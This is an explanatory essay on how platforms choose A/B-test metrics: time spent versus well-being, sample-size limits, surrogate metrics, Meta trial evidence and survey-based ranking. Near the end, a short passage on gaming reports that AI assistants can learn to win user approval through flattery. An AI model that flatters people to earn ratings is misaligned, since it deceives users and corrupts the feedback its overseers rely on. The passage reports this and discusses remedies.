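A company can limit the damage from an imperfect proxy by checking its results against a better measure. But companies decide most product changes with short experiments, which give clear results on only a few measures. These usually include time spent but not measures closer to well-being, partly for statistical reasons and partly because of how companies divide up work, give credit and earn money.

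### How a metric decides a launch

A company can find out whether a new ranking formula is better than its current one by running an A/B test, in which software randomly assigns users to one of the two versions. Random assignment makes the groups alike, so a difference too large to be chance must come from the formula. By convention, a difference is statistically significant if two identical versions would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time.

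A test of a product change can compare hundreds of metrics, so someone has to choose which of them will determine whether the change launches. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012), a paper about experiments at Microsoft, calls the deciding measure the overall evaluation criterion (OEC). The OEC can be one metric or a weighted sum of several, and it is the test's objective function.

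In their textbook on online experiments, Kohavi, Tang and Xu (2020) write that the metrics used to judge an experiment must be computable, sensitive, timely and measurable before it ends. The opening chapter, *Introduction and Motivation*, suggests a period of one to two weeks. The metrics should also predict the company's long-term goals, and the chapter says the hard part is finding metrics that meet all these requirements.

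Companies add guardrail metrics, which they don't try to raise but won't allow to fall below a set level, even to improve another metric. In 2012 an engineer at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, tested longer titles for advertisements. Revenue rose by 12%, which was worth more than $100 million a year in the United States alone, and the jump set off an alarm meant to catch bugs. Bing's main measures of user experience did not fall significantly, so the gain counted as real progress.

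*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year. Even 10,000 a year is about 40 every working day. Managers also consider costs and benefits that the metrics miss, but they can't debate 40 changes a day at length.

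### The Bing bug

A bug in one Bing experiment gave users very poor search results. The number of distinct queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user rose by more than 30%. People had to search again to find what they wanted and clicked on more advertisements because the ordinary results were so bad. The two main long-term goals of Bing's executives were Bing's share of all search queries and its revenue per search. The bug would have scored as an improvement worth launching under an overall evaluation criterion (OEC) that rewarded queries and revenue.

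To find a better criterion, Kohavi and colleagues split the number of queries into three parts:

queries per month = users × sessions per user × queries per session

A session begins with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. Someone with ten sessions a month and two queries in each makes 20 queries a month. If bad results raise queries per session to 2.2, the total rises to 22. If the person then loses patience and has only eight sessions a month, the total falls to 17.6, but the test may end before that happens.

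Queries per session should therefore go down, as long as people still find what they need, while sessions per user should go up because satisfied people come back. The number of users is not a useful metric because the company decides how many people to put in each group. Bing made sessions per user a key part of its OEC, and a later experiment supported this choice. Sigerson and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which Bing deliberately made its results worse, and users put more effort into rewording their queries but gradually came back less often.

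Sessions per user suits a search engine because people usually arrive with a task. On a feed, habitual visits would also raise the metric. The bug was also easy to recognise because the search results were obviously bad. A subtle loss of quality that raised queries by 1% would probably have passed for an improvement.

### How many users a test needs

A metric can fit the goal well and still be useless in a test, if the test can't tell its movements from chance. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, give a simple rule for the number of users needed in each group:

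n = 16σ²/δ²

Here σ is the metric's standard deviation across users, and δ is the smallest change the company wants to detect. The rule comes from the following steps:

1. The difference between the two group averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n), which is the typical size of the error due to chance.
2. To be significant at the 5% level, the observed difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero.
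3. Observed differences scatter around the true one. For the test to detect the change 80% of the time, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors further out.
4. So δ = 2.8 × σ√(2/n). Solving for n gives 15.7σ²/δ², which the rule rounds up to 16.

Suppose daily time on a feed has a standard deviation of 40 minutes, and the company wants to detect a change of 24 seconds, one hundredth of that. The test then needs 160,000 users in each group. A large platform can manage this easily because its servers log time spent for everyone.

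Suppose the company asks users whether their time was well spent, and 2% of them answer. To detect a change of one hundredth of a standard deviation, it still needs 160,000 answers from each group, so it has to ask 8 million people in each.

| Smallest change to detect (standard deviations) | Users per group for time spent | Users per group for the survey |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 40,000 | 2 million |
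| 0.01 | 160,000 | 8 million |
| 0.005 | 640,000 | 32 million |

According to *Introduction and Motivation*, companies improve their key metrics mostly through many changes that each improve them by 0.1% to 2%. A platform with a billion users could still run the survey, and one answer could count towards every experiment that user is in. The main obstacles for the largest platforms are therefore cost and annoying users. Most other companies don't have enough users to ask.

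The same arithmetic makes satisfaction surveys less useful as guardrails. If a test has 160,000 users per group, just enough to reliably detect a change of 0.01 standard deviations in time spent, only 3,200 in each group will answer the survey. The smallest change in satisfaction the test can reliably detect is then 0.07 standard deviations, seven times as large. A company could truthfully report no statistically significant fall in satisfaction even if satisfaction fell several times as much, in standard deviations, as time spent rose.

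Some metrics are recorded but respond too weakly to be useful in experiments. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026) explains that a subscription service such as Netflix can see who has cancelled by the end of a test, but that most product changes affect cancellations too little to detect. If 95% of subscribers renew, for example, detecting a change of 0.1 percentage points takes 760,000 people per group. Experimenters therefore use engagement, which responds more strongly, as a proxy for their "north star", the metric that directly measures business success.

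Chou works out how to weight the proxy against the north star, and finds that the proxy should count for less in larger tests, since a large enough test can measure the north star itself. In Chou's main simulation, effects on the proxy and effects on the north star have a correlation of 0.8. After adjusting for the metrics' different scales, the formula gives the proxy about 99% of the weight with 1,000 users per group and 56% with 20,000. Chou also shows that demanding stronger statistical evidence shifts weight towards the most precise metrics, which can lead an engineer to rely on clicks even when another metric follows the north star more closely.

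### Delay, attribution and missing answers

Many important outcomes arrive too late to affect the decision. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) notes that outcomes such as long-term retention may take 30, 60 or 90 days to develop. Users also join a test gradually. In one of the paper's examples, they join in ten batches, and at a review in the third week, seven batches have joined but only two have final outcomes.

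Waiting matters because some effects start small. Experts at the workshop said that when a social media platform changes its ranking, the effect on the number of daily users takes about a month to reach half its eventual size. If the effect follows a standard exponential curve, only about 15% of it has appeared after a week. Because the required number of users depends on the square of the effect, detecting it then takes about 45 times as many people as detecting the full effect. But running a test for longer doesn't always help. Kohavi and colleagues found that for several of Bing's key metrics, the uncertainty in the measured effect did not shrink as the experiment went on.

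An A/B test can show that one version of the product caused a difference, but only if the groups don't affect each other. Suppose a new formula rewards angry posts, and writers respond by getting angrier. Users in both groups will read those posts, so both groups will be worse off and the test may find no difference between them. Random assignment also doesn't show which of the thousands of posts in a feed caused the change.

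Another problem is that satisfied and dissatisfied users may answer a survey at different rates, which biases the result however many people are asked. Suppose half of a feed's users are satisfied, and 3% of satisfied users answer the survey but only 1% of dissatisfied users do. Of those who answer, 75% will be satisfied. If a new version drives away a fifth of the dissatisfied users, this figure will rise to 79% although nobody is happier.

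### Predicting the long run from a short test

Companies try to avoid the delay by using surrogate metrics, short-term measures that predict a long-term outcome. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes a well-known example from Google's study of how many advertisements to show beside search results.

Showing more advertisements brings in more money straight away. But people who see a lot of poor ones gradually learn to ignore them, which Google calls ads blindness. If Google shows 10% more advertisements and users become 12% less likely to click on each, total clicks fall by about 3%. An experiment that stops before users learn to ignore the advertisements will show a gain.

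This learning is hard to measure because the immediate effect of the extra advertisements is much larger, and it changes with the seasons and with other updates. To isolate the learning, Google ran the experiment for months and then showed both groups the same thing. Any difference in clicking after that had to come from what users had learned earlier.

To track users' learning as it happened, Google also picked a new random set of users each day and gave them the new version for that day only. It compared them with users who had been on the new version all along. Both groups saw the same advertisements that day, so they differed only in their past experience. Users' willingness to click moved towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve.

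Google then built models that predicted this learning from measures available in a short test. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) report in *Focus on the Long-Term* that the learning depended on the quality of the advertisements people had seen or clicked on, including their relevance and the quality of the page they linked to. Google used the models to build a new OEC. It also changed the ranking of advertisements in 2011 and, over two years, cut the number on its mobile search pages by about half. Hohnhold and colleagues say this was good for both users and the business.

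In this case, a better metric led Google to show people fewer advertisements. But each study took about three months, so Google had very few results to build its models from, and it found the effects of changes to page design much harder to predict. The outcome was still commercial. It served users because annoyed people stop clicking, but some harms to users don't reduce clicks. To build a surrogate for well-being in the same way, a company would first have to measure well-being in many long experiments.

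Netflix has checked its surrogates on a larger scale. *PROXIMA* (2026) summarises a study of 200 A/B tests with 1,098 versions, in which predictions after 14 days agreed with results after 63 days 95% of the time. But only 79% of the predictions that favoured a launch were right. Both figures can be true because most ideas fail. Suppose 14 of 100 versions are predicted to succeed and 11 of them do, along with two of the other 86. The predictions are then right for 95 versions, but three of the 14 launches are mistakes.

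Looking for surrogate metrics in ordinary usage data is easier than running experiments, but these data can mislead badly. *Introduction and Motivation* gives the example of Microsoft's Office 365, where users who see more error messages and crashes are less likely to cancel. Heavy users run into more errors and also have more reason to stay, so adding errors wouldn't make users less likely to cancel.

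The experts at the workshop largely agreed that short-term and long-term effects usually point in the same direction. One of the main exceptions they named was changes to the quality of content. Sigerson and colleagues list several examples from feeds:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sends only relevant notifications | Less time spent | More time spent after a year |
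| Facebook removes some quality measures from a test group's ranking | More activity by most measures after a month | Less activity after two years |
| YouTube demotes "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time higher than in the comparison group after three months |

In all three cases, a company that relied on the early result would have chosen the worse content. We can't tell from these examples how common such reversals are because, as the experts pointed out, companies may be more likely to publish surprising ones. The later results also measure use of the product, so they show that poor content eventually puts people off, but not how it affects their lives.

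The experts also preferred simple surrogates to elaborate ones. Often the best choice was the short-term version of the long-term metric, such as daily visits this week as a guide to daily visits in six months. A complicated index may predict slightly better, but colleagues stop trusting it if nobody can explain why it moved.

### Coordination, credit, revenue and competition

A shared number lets many people work towards the same end without constant discussion. At Bing, several hundred people share the goal of improving one measure of search quality by 2% a year, and the company adds up the gains from everything they launch. Some of the thousands of variants they test win by luck, so a team gets credit only for the gain it achieves when it repeats the experiment. This largely removes the exaggeration that comes from picking winners by a noisy score.

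Metrics also let junior staff overrule senior staff. Greg Linden, an engineer at Amazon, built a prototype that recommended products based on what was in a customer's shopping cart. A senior marketing executive thought it would distract people from paying and told him to stop. Linden tested it anyway, and it won by such a wide margin that Amazon launched it. Without a metric, the company would probably have followed the executive's opinion, and opinions about new features are often wrong. At Microsoft, only about a third of the ideas that teams tested improved the metric they were meant to improve.

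Companies have a financial reason to prefer some metrics over others. If people spend another ten minutes on a feed, the company can show them more advertisements the same day. Greater well-being may also bring in money, through loyalty or reputation, but later and less predictably. A manager asking for more staff can point to a rise in time spent much more easily than to a rise in well-being.

Competition adds to the pressure. Bing's share of queries can rise only if another search engine's share falls. Among American teenagers in 2024, 73% used YouTube daily, 57% used TikTok and 50% used Instagram, according to Pew Research figures in the First Judicial District Court of New Mexico's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). If Instagram gives up ten minutes of a teenager's evening for the teenager's sake, the teenager may spend them on TikTok. Instagram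 would then lose revenue without helping the teenager. Each company can therefore have a reason to keep maximising the time people spend on its app, even if all of them would prefer to stop.

### Paying for the work that shows

Strong rewards for a metric can harm a company even by its own standards. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained why in a 1991 paper on what they called the multitask problem. An employer wants two kinds of work but can measure only one. The worker decides how to divide their effort, and more effort on one task makes effort on the other more tiring or costly. The employer pays a salary plus a bonus for each unit of measured work. In a simple version of the model, the best bonus is:

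bonus = (v₁ − s × v₂) / (1 + r)

Here v₁ is the value to the employer of a unit of measured work, v₂ is the value of a unit of unmeasured work, and s is how many units of unmeasured work the worker gives up for each extra measured unit. The term r is larger when the measure is noisy and when the worker dislikes risk, because people want compensation for pay that depends on luck.

Suppose a product team can spend its time raising engagement, which the company measures, or fixing things that make users miserable, which it doesn't measure. Each unit of either is worth $100 to the company, and each extra unit of engagement work displaces 0.6 units of the other. If we ignore risk, the best bonus is $40 per unit of engagement work. A bonus of $100, the full value of the work, would draw too much effort away from the users' problems. If each unit of engagement work displaced a full unit of the other,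 the best bonus would be zero, and the company should pay a flat salary.

Holmström and Milgrom's example was schoolteachers. If a school pays them by their pupils' test scores, they may teach to the test and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. Holmström and Milgrom also use the model to suggest giving measured and unmeasured tasks to different people, so that a bonus for one kind of task doesn't draw effort from the other. A feed company could have a separate team for users' problems, though somebody would still have to decide between the teams when they disagreed about a launch.

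The model applies to promotions and praise as well as bonuses. It also seems to fit feeds, since Moehring and colleagues observe that companies reward product teams for short-term gains in usage. But it assumes that the employer values the unmeasured work. A company interested only in this year's advertising revenue might be happy with how its staff divide their time.

### When people come to care about the number

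In Holmström and Milgrom's model, workers know that the metric isn't the whole goal. They follow it because they are paid to, and they would go back to the other work if the bonus disappeared. In *Value Capture* (2024), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a deeper change. A person with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually as a number, and starts making decisions based on that version instead. For example, someone buys a fitness tracker to get healthier and ends up caring about the step count.

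Nguyen's explanation is that the simple version is clear and easy to share. A number means much the same to everyone in a large organisation because it leaves out details that only some would understand. That makes it useful for coordination but a poor substitute for values people have worked out for their own circumstances.

A designer might join a social media company to help people keep in touch with their friends. At first, the designer treats the number of daily visits as a rough sign of success. After several years of reviewing that number every morning, the designer may consider a feature a failure if it helps people but leaves daily visits unchanged. Reducing a bonus tied to daily visits would do little to change this, because the designer no longer sees anything missing from the metric.

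Nguyen supports this account with examples, so we can't tell from it how often value capture happens in product teams. Some companies also take precautions against it. *Introduction and Motivation* describes teams at Google, LinkedIn and Microsoft whose job is to check the company's metrics and replace those that stop working. But such a team needs a view of what the company wants that doesn't come from the metrics.

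### The case for few metrics

With many metrics, it is easy to find a favourable one. Kohavi and colleagues show how often a significant improvement is false even when a test has only one metric. Suppose a company tests 1,000 ideas, of which 100 work. Tests with the usual settings detect 80 of the good ideas, but also show a significant improvement for 2.5% of the 900 useless ones, or about 22. So about 22% of the apparent successes are false.

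Now suppose each test has 20 independent metrics, and a team can claim success if any of them improves significantly. A useless idea then has a 40% chance of appearing to work. About 360 of the 900 useless ideas will pass, along with 88 of the good ones, so 80% of the apparent successes will be false. Real metrics overlap, which usually makes the problem less severe. But a team that wants to launch can make it worse by also choosing between time periods and groups of users.

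Too many guardrail metrics produce too many false alarms. If each of 20 independent guardrails has a 2.5% chance of a false alarm, about 40% of harmless changes will set off at least one. Somebody then has to investigate or hold a meeting, which delays useful improvements. Teams may also learn to ignore the alarms.

These are good reasons to fix a simple decision rule before the test begins, but not to choose engagement as the metric. A weighted sum can include surveys, reports of bad experiences and late-night use, and still produce a single number, so nobody can pick out the favourable results afterwards. Designers leave such measures out either for statistical reasons, because they are noisier or slower, or for a commercial reason, because they conflict with revenue.

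### Time targets at Meta

Two trials in 2026 made some of Meta's internal targets public. A 20-year-old woman known as Kaley sued the owners of Instagram and YouTube in Los Angeles over harm to her mental health, and the state of New Mexico sued Meta in Santa Fe over harm to children.

Mark Zuckerberg testified in Los Angeles on 18 February. Michigan Public's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* reports that Kaley's lawyer, Mark Lanier, showed documents with goals to increase the time that 10-year-olds spent on Instagram, where the minimum age is 13. Zuckerberg said he didn't remember the context of an email from more than ten years ago. Lanier also showed later "milestones" that projected a rise in daily use from 40 minutes per user in 2023 to 46 in 2026, according to the Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social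 media addiction trial* (2026).

Zuckerberg had told Congress that he doesn't give the Instagram team goals for increasing the time people spend. *Zuckerberg on whether addictive things get used more* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports that some documents seemed to contradict this. Zuckerberg replied that Meta once had such goals, but he had decided to drop them and focus on usefulness. He called time spent a "proxy" for whether people find the platform valuable, on the assumption that people use valuable things more. When Lanier asked whether people might also use something more because they are addicted to it, Zuckerberg said this could be true but he didn't think it applied to Instagram.

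A milestone may be a forecast or a target, depending on whether anyone had to act when use fell short. But even if Meta dropped every time goal for its teams, its ranking formula and launch tests could still favour time spent. In the earlier example, a test could detect a gain of 24 seconds a day, and just 15 launches of that size would raise daily use from 40 minutes to 46. And if Meta judges usefulness partly by time spent, replacing a time goal with a usefulness goal may not change much.

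In the New Mexico case, the court found that Meta uses algorithms that maximise engagement for all users, including teenagers. An internal presentation from June 2023 described the ranking of teenagers' feeds as "especially driven by engagement terms". Zuckerberg had told the Los Angeles jury that he disagreed with descriptions of the algorithm as designed simply to maximise engagement. Arvind Narayanan, who testified in New Mexico as an expert on social media algorithms, said Meta commonly ran very short experiments. He said the company could instead measure long-run value, ask users more often what they value, and give more weight to safety and well-being.

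Short experiments are normal in the industry, where most last two weeks or less, so this practice alone doesn't show that Meta was unusually careless. But Meta could also run long ones. Facebook tested its notifications for more than a year and followed the group with fewer quality measures for two. A Meta presentation from May 2020 included a diagram in which fewer notifications led to fewer sessions and then to less time spent. Facebook's long experiment found the same thing at first and the opposite after a year. (Facebook kept only relevant notifications in that experiment, and teenagers on Instagram may respond differently.)

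Meta could also measure some harms. An August 2022 presentation estimated that 18.3% of teenagers who used Instagram in a given week showed behaviour associated with problematic use, and that 7.4% used it at times of night when it was likely to displace sleep. Late-night use, like time spent, is recorded in the logs, so a company can measure it for everyone within days. The sample-size problem that makes surveys difficult therefore doesn't explain why a company would leave a metric like this out of launch decisions. Revenue and competition are more plausible reasons.

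Zuckerberg argued that maximising attention would be bad business, because people who have a bad experience will stop using the product. Facebook's experiment with fewer quality measures partly supports him. Users who got a worse feed were more active after a month and became less active only later, so a team that ran the usual two-week test would have launched the worse feed.

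## Well-being as an optimisation target

Late-night use is easy to log, but a company that wants its ranking formula to serve well-being also has to decide what well-being is. Philosophers' theories fall into three main groups, and which version of a feed is best can depend on which group the company draws on.

### What counts as well-being

Hedonists think a life goes well if it contains a lot of pleasure and little suffering. Preference theorists think it goes well if people get what they want, whether or not it feels good. Objective list theorists think that some things, such as friendship, knowledge and health, are good even for people who neither enjoy nor want them.

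Suppose a company tests three versions of its feed and gets these (invented) results:

| Version | Average mood during use (0–10) | Posts the user wanted to see | Users who then contacted a friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comedy clips | 7.5 | 55% | 10% |
| Topics the user asked for | 6.0 | 80% | 15% |
| News from friends | 6.5 | 60% | 40% |

A hedonist would launch the comedy clips, and a preference theorist would launch the topics that users asked for. An objective list theorist who cares most about friendship would launch the news from friends.

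Each theory leaves some choices open. Hedonists care about the whole day, so the comedy version might lose if it keeps people up late and leaves them feeling terrible in the morning. Preference theorists have to decide which wants count, and many count only those a person would have if well informed. List theorists have to decide what belongs on the list. Harvard University's *AI and Flourishing Initiative* includes financial security and the health of the planet. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2023) lists more than 30 values for systems that choose content, including privacy, tradition and awe.

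The theories also disagree about chronological feeds, which many people say they want. In a September 2026 YouGov poll, *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, 46% of Americans preferred chronological feeds and 26% preferred algorithmic ones, though the heaviest users preferred algorithmic feeds by 44% to 38%. A preference theorist would see this as a reason to offer chronological feeds, at least to the people who want them. But when Meta tried nearly chronological feeds in 2020, the share of views going to untrustworthy content rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. Those figures come from *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a review based on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. Anyone whose list of goods includes knowledge would count that rise against chronological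 feeds.

### Ways of asking people

The broadest surveys ask about life as a whole. The Satisfaction with Life Scale, from 1985, has five statements such as "I am satisfied with my life". People rate their agreement with each from 1 to 7, which gives a total between 5 and 35. They apply their own standards, so the scale is closest to a preference theory. The PERMA Profiler works more like an objective list, with separate scores for positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. (Engagement here means being absorbed in what one is doing, and has nothing to do with clicks.)

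Momentary reports record how people feel at the time, which suits a hedonist view of well-being. For example, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes an experiment in which short questions about anger and sadness appeared in people's X feeds.

Item-level questions, such as "Was this worth your time?", are about a single post or video. They provide the least information about someone's life but are the most useful for ranking, because the platform knows which item each answer refers to.

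Small changes in the wording of a survey can affect the answers. Cunningham and colleagues report that users often give significantly different answers when asked whether a post angers them and whether it would anger people in general. On five-point scales, nearly everyone picks 4 or 5. YouTube dealt with this by offering mostly positive options, from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding", so that viewers could distinguish good videos from very good ones.

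Some researchers use a language model instead of a survey. *Beyond Likes* (2025) has one rate how well a post reflects life satisfaction and the PERMA elements. This costs little and covers every post, but it rates the post rather than its effect on the reader. A cheerful holiday photo could score highly and still make a lonely person feel worse.

### How answers enter a ranking formula

Only a tiny fraction of views come with a survey answer, so platforms use the answers they have to predict the rest. The process has four steps:

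1. Show the question after randomly chosen posts, including posts that the user skipped.
2. Train a model to predict the answer from what the platform knows about the user and the post.
3. Add the prediction to the ranking formula, with a weight.
4. Check the predictions against answers that the model never saw in training, then run an A/B test and survey both groups again.

Suppose post P has an engagement score of 1.0 and a 30% chance that the user would call it worth their time, while post Q scores 0.8 and has a 70% chance. If the survey prediction has weight w, the totals are 1.0 + 0.3w and 0.8 + 0.7w, so Q ranks first when w is above 0.5. As with other weights, somebody has to choose w. If the company picks whichever value brings the most users back, people's answers will count only as far as they help retention.

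The predictions are weak. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. If both follow bell curves, the tenth of posts with the highest predictions would get actual answers averaging only 0.35 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.75 for a perfect predictor. That is still a real improvement when it applies to every post in a feed, but the model will often be wrong about individual posts.

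### Meta's question about coming back

Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Retentive Relevance*, give an unusually full account of this process. The researchers work at Meta, and they tested three questions on a large platform's video feed in 18 countries, collecting between about 59,000 and 76,000 answers to each:

- How likely are you to return to the platform to view more posts like this?
- To what extent does this video match your interests?
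- Was this video worth your time?

Some groups answer surveys more often than others, so the researchers gave extra weight to answers from underrepresented groups. For example, if 4% of heavy users answer and 1% of light users do, each light user's answer should count four times as much as a heavy user's. This corrects for differences that the platform records, such as age and activity, but not for unhappy users ignoring the survey if their logs look the same as those of happy users.

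The researchers then checked which survey answers helped predict whether a user would come back the next day. Without any survey answers, their model was right 78% of the time. Adding answers to the question about returning raised this to 83%, while adding answers to the "worth your time" question didn't raise it.

They therefore built the ranking change around the question about returning. A second model predicts p, the probability of a favourable answer. A video gets a fixed boost if p is above 0.76 and loses points if p is below 0.38, in proportion to how far p is below that threshold. The researchers set the lower threshold so that about 60% of the model's unfavourable predictions would be right, which means roughly 40% of the demoted videos would have got a favourable answer.

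In a 14-day A/B test, "not interested" feedback fell by 2.6% and reported content by 1.36%. Sessions per user rose by 0.03%.

People apparently saw fewer videos they disliked, which is a benefit. But the survey measured whether people expected to come back, and someone with a habit they regret could truthfully answer "very likely". If a company keeps only the questions that predict retention, the remaining questions will tend to be about whether people plan to return. Bakhshi and colleagues note that a test this short can't show whether users benefit in the long run.

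### YouTube: clicks, watch time, satisfaction

YouTube has changed its objective more than once. In 2012 it switched from maximising clicks alone to maximising a combination of clicks and watch time. A misleading title can attract a click, but the viewer soon leaves. Cunningham and colleagues report that clicks fell at first and that retention rose in the long run.

Watch time is also a flawed target, because a viewer can spend an hour on something and regret it. According to *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being* (Stray, 2020), YouTube began using measures of satisfaction around 2015. It asks some viewers what they thought of a video and trains a model to predict how other viewers would answer. By 2019 its engineers had described a ranking system that weighed these predictions against predicted engagement.

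YouTube kept the old metrics and added new ones, so its objective is now a compromise between them. It hasn't published the weights, and there seems to be no public experiment showing how much the surveys improved viewers' lives, or even their satisfaction.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook was asking users about their feeds well before 2018. Zhang and Chen's *Using Qualitative Feedback to Show Relevant Stories* (2016) describes a panel of more than a thousand people who rated their experience every day, and surveys of tens of thousands more.

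In January 2018 Facebook announced that it would rank posts to encourage "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, and presented the change as good for users' well-being. Zuckerberg warned that people would probably spend less time on the site. He told investors the same month that changes made in late 2017, such as showing fewer viral videos, had already cut use by about 50 million hours a day, or roughly two minutes per daily user.

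The formula still counted behaviour, mainly comments, reactions and reshares. It counted comments made in furious arguments as well as those from old friends. In internal documents made public in 2021, Facebook's researchers warned that publishers and political parties had noticed this and were turning towards outrage. Another internal analysis, from 2020, found that users were more likely to call a post "bad for the world" if it had very high reach.

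Facebook staff proposed reducing the weight on predicted reshares in the feed's ranking. According to a manager's note from 2020, Zuckerberg was open to testing a broad version of this but wouldn't launch it if it substantially reduced "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), a metric Facebook had adopted two years earlier as a means to well-being. The company was now protecting that metric from a change meant to make the feed healthier. In 2021 it removed the weight on predicted comments and shares for political posts.

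In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people, comparing users who had the new ranking with a group that had gone without it for six months. It found no difference in general well-being. If the groups were equal in size, the survey could have reliably detected a difference of about 0.02 standard deviations, so any average benefit or harm was probably tiny. In another test, the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction with Facebook rose by 0.5%.

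Narrower changes have worked better. When Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12% over 15 days. In a 2022 analysis, Facebook used signs of dislike, such as closing a post, to predict what people wouldn't want. "Worth your time" answers improved by 3.3%, and viral inflammatory content fell by 8–10%. Cunningham and colleagues quote one platform's advice that "a narrow scope works", since a company can much more easily reduce the unwanted messages teenagers get from strangers than raise their general well-being.

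### Experiments on alternative rankings

Outside researchers can now use a browser extension to re-rank posts before users see them, without the platform's permission. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such experiment, which covered 9,386 American adults on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. Some kept the platforms' usual rankings, and the rest got one of five alternatives. Two of these moved up posts that showed qualities such as curiosity and compassion, and one also moved down insults and outrage. The others added news from credible sources, or replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes or were likely to appeal to both parties.

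| Outcome, all five rankings combined | Effect |
|---|---|
| Hostility between parties (index) | −0.027 standard deviations |
| Quality of experience on the platforms (index) | −0.038 standard deviations |
| Trust in other people | +1.7 points out of 100 |
| Active time on Facebook | −0.37 minutes a day |
| Active time on Reddit | −0.20 minutes a day |
| Active time on X | +0.32 minutes a day |
| Well-being | No significant effect |

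The changes to the feed made people slightly less partisan but also made their experience slightly worse. An objective list theorist who values tolerance might consider that progress, while a hedonist might prefer the old feed. This conflict may be avoidable. The ranking that promoted constructive posts and demoted outrage reduced hostility by 0.042 standard deviations without a significant fall in the quality of people's experience. Adding news reduced hostility by about the same amount but lowered the experience score by 0.068.

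The study had ten main outcomes. If these were independent and none of the rankings had any effect, the chance of at least one result with p below 0.05 would still be 40%, so the fall in hostility is fairly weak evidence by itself. It is more convincing alongside earlier work. The gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 2.1 points in the experiment that put questions about anger and sadness in X feeds. That experiment moved hostile political posts up or down for about a week and found no significant change in the usual engagement metrics.

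Researchers don't need an extension to study Bluesky, a social network that allows custom feeds. Northwestern University (2026) describes a study by William Brady and colleagues that gave 2,000 users one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. The engagement-based feed increased moral outrage and political content. The chronological feed and the feed that gave less prominence to the most politically extreme accounts both showed people less of this content and still gave them a positive experience.

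None of these experiments trained a ranking on people's well-being over time. In WIRED's *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement*, a group of academics described a plan to do something close to that with Meta employees. They would repeatedly ask volunteers on Facebook about their experiences on the feed, such as getting good advice or spending time with friends. After three months, they would model how the contents of each person's feed related to later answers, then repeat the experiment with posts chosen to improve those answers. This would test optimising for well-being much more directly than re-ranking by a theory of what is good for people, but the team doesn't appear to have published any results.

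### Gaming and missing answers

Once survey answers affect ranking, creators have a reason to influence them. Influencing them is harder than asking for likes, because the platform chooses at random which users to survey. Creators can still learn what kinds of posts the prediction model scores highly and imitate them, so the platform needs to keep collecting new answers.

Platforms can also game surveys by choosing the question. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a company can try wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a controversial change. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. Publishing the question and the alternatives would make this easier to spot.

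The problem is more serious for AI assistants because they write what people rate. As the GPT-4o update showed, an assistant can learn to win approval by flattering people. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models that optimise for well-being, suggests asking users days or weeks after a conversation, and using their answers for training only after researchers have validated them. It also proposes testing whether repeated conversations deepen reliance on the assistant or leave people with regrets. The delay would help with flattery only if users had seen through it by the time they were asked.

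The shortage of survey answers limits launch tests more than ranking. An A/B test needs enough answers in each group to detect a small difference, whereas Meta's researchers trained a model for a whole video feed on fewer than 64,000 answers. Even so, the Knight-Georgetown Institute finds that the use of surveys in recommendations is "far from pervasive". Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement* proposes paying a panel of users to answer a question every day. Unlike occasional surveys, this would also show how the same person's answers change as the ranking changes.

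### Small, slow effects

Ranking changes typically move broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations, even after one to six months. If scores on a life-satisfaction scale from 5 to 35 have a standard deviation of 6 points, that is less than 0.3 points. A sceptic could reasonably conclude that ranking has little effect on how people's lives go.

Averages can hide effects on a small group. Diet videos, for example, are harmless to most people but may be dangerous to someone with an eating disorder. A change that improves well-being by half a standard deviation for one user in a hundred raises the average by only 0.005 standard deviations, which almost no experiment would detect.

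Another is that experiments on individuals miss changes in what people post. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people learn from ranking which posts spread, and that this gradually changes the information available to everyone. Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform adopted their rankings for all its users, partly for this reason and partly because they couldn't change feeds on phones. This is plausible, but changes in supply can also make things worse, as when publishers responded to Facebook's 2018 formula with angrier content.

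### Who chooses the values?

A company that ranks posts by what it thinks is good for people may be overriding their own judgement. Cosmos Institute's *The Model and the Tree* objects even to optimising for human flourishing, arguing that a good life has to be one's own work. On this view, a feed that made all the right choices for someone would still deprive them of the chance to choose for themselves.

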